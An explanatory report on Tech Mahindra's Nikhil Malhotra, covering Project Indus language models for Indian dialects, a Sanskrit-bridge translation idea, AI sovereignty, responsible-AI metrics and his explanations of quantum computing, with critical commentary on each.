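It is unclear what the team started from. Tech Mahindra describes the model as a scaled-up version of the first Indus, and before the summit advertised it as a model "Built from Scratch" that was being turned into an education model. But the first Indus has 1.2 billion parameters and the new model has 8 billion, and further training alone does not add parameters. Developers can enlarge a trained model, but they more often train a new one or adapt an existing model of the right size.

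NVIDIA's account suggests that the team adapted an existing model. In *India Fuels Its AI Mission With NVIDIA*, Puri writes that the model was "built with Nemotron" and that the team fine-tuned it with NVIDIA's tools. Puri describes Sarvam's models as trained from scratch and BharatGen's as developed from the ground up, but uses neither phrase for Tech Mahindra's. This is not conclusive, because NVIDIA also uses the name Nemotron for data and software, and Tech Mahindra said in its announcement that it was exploring Nemotron models for later versions.

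So the education model is probably adapted from somebody else's open model, but neither company has named one. Agarwal and Jain classify Indian models by how much of the work was done in India, but they could not classify Tech Mahindra's because there was too little public documentation.

### The latest experiment and use in schools

In a later Tech Mahindra paper, *Hybrid AI Architectures for Multilingual Education*, Malhotra and two colleagues describe an experiment that openly starts from an NVIDIA model. They fine-tuned Nemotron 3.5 Lightning for India's national school curriculum. The model has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, which reduces the compute needed to run it.

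They began with a 39-minute trial on 1,000 examples. The full run used 112,000 educational records, or about 58 million tokens, and took just under 13 hours. By the end, the model predicted 87.61% of tokens correctly. This figure does not measure how many school questions it answered correctly, because many tokens in an answer are easy to predict from the words before them, and a wrong result in a calculation may differ from the right one by a single token.

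The team reported that the model reasoned well in physics, chemistry, mathematics and biology, with the best results in English and Hindi. Fine-tuning helped with formulas and calculations and made answers in Dogri and Kashmiri more accurate. In less common languages, however, the model sometimes switched to a neighbouring language or mixed scripts. The team concluded that better language data would help more than a larger model. That is plausible given these errors, but they did not publish scores by language or subject.

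They now describe Project Indus's strategy as combining open models with local adaptation and synthetic data. This is a reasonable way to build a teaching tool, and the dialect text from the first model could still help.

No school is publicly known to use the education model yet. Tech Mahindra showed it at the summit and says it could help millions of students, but has not named a school or state education department that has adopted it. The first Indus model seems to have few users. The copy under the lab's name on Hugging Face was downloaded 28 times in one month, though that count excludes the original copy under Malhotra's name and any use by Tech Mahindra's clients.

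## What has he said in public about AI, language and quantum computing?

In a July 2017 article excerpted on Thinkers360, well before Project Indus, Malhotra predicted that speech recognition, language software and AI would replace traditional business operations. He also predicted a new job, the "Neuro-Linguistic" programmer, who would train machines to process human language. The job forecast was decent, since AI companies now pay many people to write and rate answers for language models. Tech Mahindra still uses a version of the passage on his author page, with generative AI and quantum security added.

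In November 2018 he gave a TEDx talk titled "It is courage that drives innovation". Its announcement is mainly about the Saarthi robot. A year later he spoke to Channel NewsAsia, a Singapore broadcaster, about AI and its effects on children. His Thinkers360 entry for the interview lists the subject but none of his opinions. He returned to TEDx in February 2020 to talk about AI inspired by neuroscience. The question in its announcement is whether Sanskrit and neuroscience could lead to a new machine that people could address in their own dialects.

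He explained the interest in neuroscience to IndiaAI that June. Machine learning usually needs a great deal of data, and his team wanted to know whether algorithms modelled on the brain's pathways could learn from less. It is a good question because a child learns to talk from far fewer words than a language model is trained on. But the first Indus model used a standard design and 22 billion tokens, so this research doesn't seem to have influenced it.

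### The case for dialects

Malhotra's main argument is about access. He told Analytics India Magazine in early 2024 that 80% of Indians do not speak English. That figure may be too low. In *AI4Bharat*, a lecture on Indian language technology, Kunchukuttan (2026) put the number of English speakers at 125 million, less than a tenth of the population.

In *Tech Mahindra Bridges India's Language Gap with AI*, a 2025 Intel customer story, Malhotra said global technology companies "do a good job with the basic languages" but leave out the dialects, which excludes a large part of the population.

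The differences can be large. *INDIC DIALECT* (2026), a collection of matching sentences in 11 dialects of Hindi and Odia, includes one about a teacher explaining how cosmic rays form. In that sentence, "told" is *batāyā* in standard Hindi and *dasayā* in Mandyali, a dialect of Himachal Pradesh, while "how" is *kaisē* in standard Hindi and *kiyāṁ* in Mandyali. The words for "cosmic rays" are nearly the same in both. A Mandyali speaker might therefore understand an answer in Hindi, but software built only for standard Hindi could easily misinterpret a question in Mandyali.

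The Intel story puts the number of dialects at more than 1,600, or 19,000 unofficially. The higher figure probably comes from the 2011 census, in which people gave about 19,500 names for their mother tongues. Many were alternative names or spellings, and officials merged them into a much shorter list. Malhotra has a narrower aim. He told Analytics India Magazine that he wanted to serve languages with 100,000 to 200,000 speakers.

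He also wants to preserve endangered dialects. He told Intel that village elders were hard to convince because they worried about "giving away their language". They had some reason to worry, since anybody can download the model and the elders have no say in how it is used later. A model is also a poor archive on its own, because it can mix a dialect with standard Hindi. The books and recordings his team collected would preserve more.

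Malhotra imagines farmers asking their phones about pesticides, and children asking about schoolwork in the language they think in. In both cases, the answers must be correct as well as in the right dialect. He told Intel that Mahindra Finance, a lender in the same group, was already using Indus to automate many tasks. But the summary of the same story describes group companies as only "looking to potentially use it", so it is unclear how much Mahindra Finance was using it.

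### Sanskrit as a common layer

Malhotra's most unusual proposal is to make Sanskrit the "base transliteration layer" for most Indian languages and dialects, in the words of his Thinkers360 profile. Transliteration means writing the words of one language in the script of another. Most major Indian scripts descend from the ancient Brahmi script and arrange similar sounds in a similar order, so converting between them is fairly easy. A shared script would help software detect when two languages use the same word, such as *vidyālaya* for "school". However, it would not translate sentences, and it need not involve the Sanskrit language.

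He may have meant something more ambitious: using Sanskrit as a bridge for translation. India's constitution lists 22 languages, including Sanskrit. Translating directly between all of them takes 22 × 21 = 462 combinations of source and target language. Going through Sanskrit takes only 42, one into Sanskrit and one out of it for each of the other 21 languages. But errors add up. If each step gets 90% of sentences right, only about 81% will normally be right after both.

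Ramachandran's 2022 article on Sanskrit and AI, *Restricted Code*, includes interviews with researchers who work on the idea. Pawan Goyal of the Indian Institute of Technology Kharagpur gave the example of translating Kannada into Hindi with few translated texts to learn from. His team would label perhaps 10,000 Kannada sentences with their grammatical features and match these to Sanskrit. The software would then list possible Hindi sentences and choose the best.

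Sanskrit suits this method because its grammar is unusually exact. More than 2,000 years ago, the scholar Panini set out 3,976 rules for building words from about 2,000 roots. Sanskrit grammar also sorts the participants in a sentence into six roles, such as agent, recipient and instrument. In "the farmer cut the wheat with a sickle", the sickle is the instrument whatever the word order, and a program can preserve that role when it translates the sentence.

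Rajeev Sangal, another supporter, told Ramachandran that translation software trained only on large amounts of text does badly in specialised fields, where its score on BLEU, a 100-point measure of similarity to human translations, can fall from 40 to 20. He thinks Panini's grammar could help there. Deepak Kumar, who worked on Sanskrit and AI in the 1980s, was more sceptical. He called the early rule-based programs "toy systems" that became unmanageable as they grew. Monojit Choudhury of Microsoft India pointed out that a single neural model could already translate among 93 languages without any bridge.

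Choudhury's objection is strong for languages with plenty of text. A bridge might still help dialects with very little text, but Hindi looks like a better bridge than Sanskrit because it is closer to most of them and has far more modern text. Sanskrit also belongs to only one of the four major language families in Kunchukuttan's lecture. Tamil, which belongs to another, has borrowed Sanskrit words but has a different grammar.

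The published Indus model does not seem to use the idea. Its model card, Makers Lab's *Indus 1.1B IT*, describes a tokeniser for Hindi and its dialects and does not mention Sanskrit. A Hugging Face user, tzman, asked about Sanskrit in *Is Sanskrit support planned?*, probably in 2024. The reply was that it was "on our radar" but had no timeline, and Malhotra's account later closed the discussion.

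One test result could suggest otherwise. *Evaluating Tokenizer Performance of Large Language Models Across Official Indian Languages* (2024) found the Indus tokeniser consistently efficient for only eight of the 22 languages, and one of the eight was Sanskrit. This is probably because people commonly write all eight in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. The eight include Bodo, which is related to Tibetan, but not Bengali or Gujarati, which are much closer to Sanskrit but have their own scripts.

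Newer software can also handle the scripts without converting them to a common one. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) covers nine of them this way. Good coverage matters because a 37-character sentence in Odia can take 21 tokens with one tokeniser and 99 with another.

### Self-reliance in AI

Malhotra told Intel that he wanted India to be "the producer, and not just consumer, of technology". In early 2024 he told Analytics India Magazine that the country had caught on to language models but was not leading, and he urged its researchers to define new algorithms. In 2025 he told Analytics Insight that India also needed more high-performance computing and closer cooperation between companies, universities and government.

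His other reason for sovereign AI is cultural. He told Intel that each country has its own biases and does not want another country's biases "projected into their AI conversations".

The first Indus model only partly meets these requirements. The team trained it on government computers in India, and anybody with a copy can run it without a foreign company's permission. But the computers had NVIDIA chips, the model uses OpenAI's GPT-2 design, and the team used PyTorch, a software framework that began at Meta. The chips are the most serious dependence because India needs foreign suppliers to replace them or add more. PyTorch and the GPT-2 design are public, so nobody can easily withdraw them. Indus can run without graphics processors, but it then uses Intel processors, which are also American.

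He also argued that India could become a producer only through frugality. Some people had expected a model built from scratch to cost millions, but his team had spent $400,000 on Indus by the time of the Intel story. He told Intel that the model "performed well" on the ARC Challenge and HellaSwag tests, but its published scores on both are about what guessing would give. So the project showed that a small budget can pay for an independent model, but it had not yet produced a good one.

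By 2025, Malhotra was more flexible about how to develop models. He told Analytics Insight that companies could either build them from the ground up or adapt global ones, and that where data is created, stored and sent was "equally critical". His openness to adapting models fits the later Indus models better than his earlier emphasis on building from scratch does.

Some people in India argue instead that effort should go to applications. Singh and Ghosh (2026) discussed this view in July in *India's AI Ambitions and the Road to Viksit Bharat*. Nidhi Singh, of the think tank Carnegie India, said guests often saw India's ability to reach its whole population through digital public services as an advantage. On this view, a farmer gains more from a useful app built on a foreign model than from a weak Indian model.

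Debjani Ghosh, of the Indian government's policy body NITI Aayog, wanted India to do both. Otherwise, she argued, India would supply the data and buy back the resulting intelligence, and a foreign supplier could cut it off in a crisis. Malhotra's position is close to hers. The risk of a cut-off is greatest for services that run on foreign computers. A company can keep using an open model it has downloaded, so adapting one gives India much of the security for less money, though it does not guarantee access to the next, better model.

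### Trust and responsible AI

In 2020 Malhotra told IndiaAI that organisations lacked trust in AI and that many people did not want machines to take decisions. He expected trustworthy, ethical AI to bring India its biggest economic gains, especially in health care, education and telecoms.

He took up ethics again in February 2022, when he was a World Economic Forum fellow. In *Supercomputers, AI and the metaverse*, Sarkar and Malhotra (2022) called for AI that is transparent, explainable, free of bias and accountable. They also wrote that AI's flaws come from its data and not from its algorithms. That is too simple, because designers can also cause flaws by choosing the wrong thing for the software to predict. For example, if a hospital gives extra care to the patients its software predicts will cost the most, it will pass over sick people who cannot afford treatment, even if every record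 is accurate.

His advice had become more practical by the 2025 Analytics Insight interview. He recommended privacy by design (building data protection into a product from the start) and sandboxes, where companies can try out new systems under supervision. He also cited the OECD's AI principles, which set broad aims such as transparency; the EU AI Act, a law with stricter rules for riskier uses; and the voluntary risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency. The NIST framework organises risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

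Malhotra proposed that companies also track several numbers. Each would catch some problems and miss others.

| Measure | What it could catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI uses sorted by risk | Systems that nobody has reviewed | Dangerous uses that staff have labelled low-risk |
| Bias metrics | Worse results for a group in the company's records | Harm to groups that the records leave out, such as speakers of a dialect |
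| Average time to detect and correct drift | Slow responses when a model gets worse | Faults present from the start, and drift that nobody notices |
| Share of regulatory audits passed | Repeated failures to follow the rules | Harm that the rules do not cover |

Drift happens when the world changes and a model's training data no longer matches it. For example, a model trained on farm loans from years of good rain may misjudge borrowers in a drought. The average time to detect drift is a useful measure, but it can be low even when one failure lasted for months. Companies would also need to track serious incidents and test for deliberate misuse, since his list covers neither directly.

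Malhotra does not appear to have said publicly whether advanced AI could escape human control. His closest comment is a general remark in an interview with Schenker, in *Interview Of The Week*, that "we are looking towards a balance between humankind and machines".

### Quantum computing

Malhotra gave his fullest explanation of quantum computing to IndiaAI in 2020. He began with superposition, explaining that two ordinary bits hold one of four combinations (00, 01, 10 or 11), while two quantum bits, or qubits, can hold "all four at the same time". This common introduction to the subject leaves out the hard part, which is getting an answer from the qubits.

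Each combination has a number called an amplitude, and the chance of measuring that combination is the square of the amplitude's size. In an equal mixture of the four, every amplitude is ½, so each combination has a ¼ chance. Measuring the qubits then gives one of the four at random, which is no more useful than rolling a four-sided die.

A quantum algorithm must therefore change the amplitudes before the measurement. Grover's algorithm, a search method, can do this for two qubits in one round. It needs a way to check whether a combination is right, but it doesn't need the answer in advance. Suppose the answer is 11.

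- The algorithm reverses the sign of the amplitude for 11. The four amplitudes are now ½, ½, ½ and −½, and their average is ¼.
- It then replaces each amplitude *a* with 2 × ¼ − *a*. The first three become 0 and the last becomes 1.

Measurement now gives 11 with certainty. With a million combinations, the algorithm needs about 785 rounds, while an ordinary computer needs about 500,000 checks on average. That is far fewer steps, but the algorithm does not try every combination at once.

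To explain entanglement, Malhotra imagined two linked particles, one in his pocket and one at the end of the universe. If he measures the one in his pocket, he said, the other "will also change". Physicists disagree about whether anything happens to the distant particle, but they agree that somebody measuring it would see nothing unusual until the two sets of results were compared. The results match more closely than any plan fixed in advance could explain, but nobody can use them to send a message faster than light.

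His third principle was tunnelling, in which a particle passes through a barrier it lacks the energy to get over. Tunnelling matters in quantum annealing, a specialised method of searching for good solutions to problems with many possible answers. It does not speed up quantum computers in general, and quantum machine learning does not depend on it. Interference, the cancelling and strengthening of amplitudes that Grover's algorithm uses, would have been a better choice.

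In *Decoding & Demystifying the Quantum World*, Malhotra made broader claims for business. The article was printed in October 2025 but may be older, since its biography of him gives the same years of experience as one from 2022. He wrote that quantum computers can decrypt data quickly, "making it useful for solving optimization problems", but these are separate uses. The quantum method that threatens common encryption relies on a special mathematical pattern that most optimisation problems lack. He also hoped that quantum computing would help India with income inequality and air pollution, but a lack of computing power is probably not the main obstacle to solving either.

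In 2022, Sarkar and Malhotra described a more realistic arrangement, in which supercomputers do most of a job and pass parts of it to a quantum computer. Malhotra also planned to use an idea from quantum physics in Project Indus. He told Analytics India Magazine in early 2024 that the team would make the model more efficient with tensor networks, which replace a large table of numbers with several smaller ones. In the simplest case, a table of 2,048 × 2,048 numbers becomes two tables of 2,048 × 64, with one-sixteenth as many numbers in total. This works on ordinary computers, usually with some loss of accuracy. He expected a release that April. The model card does not mention tensor networks.
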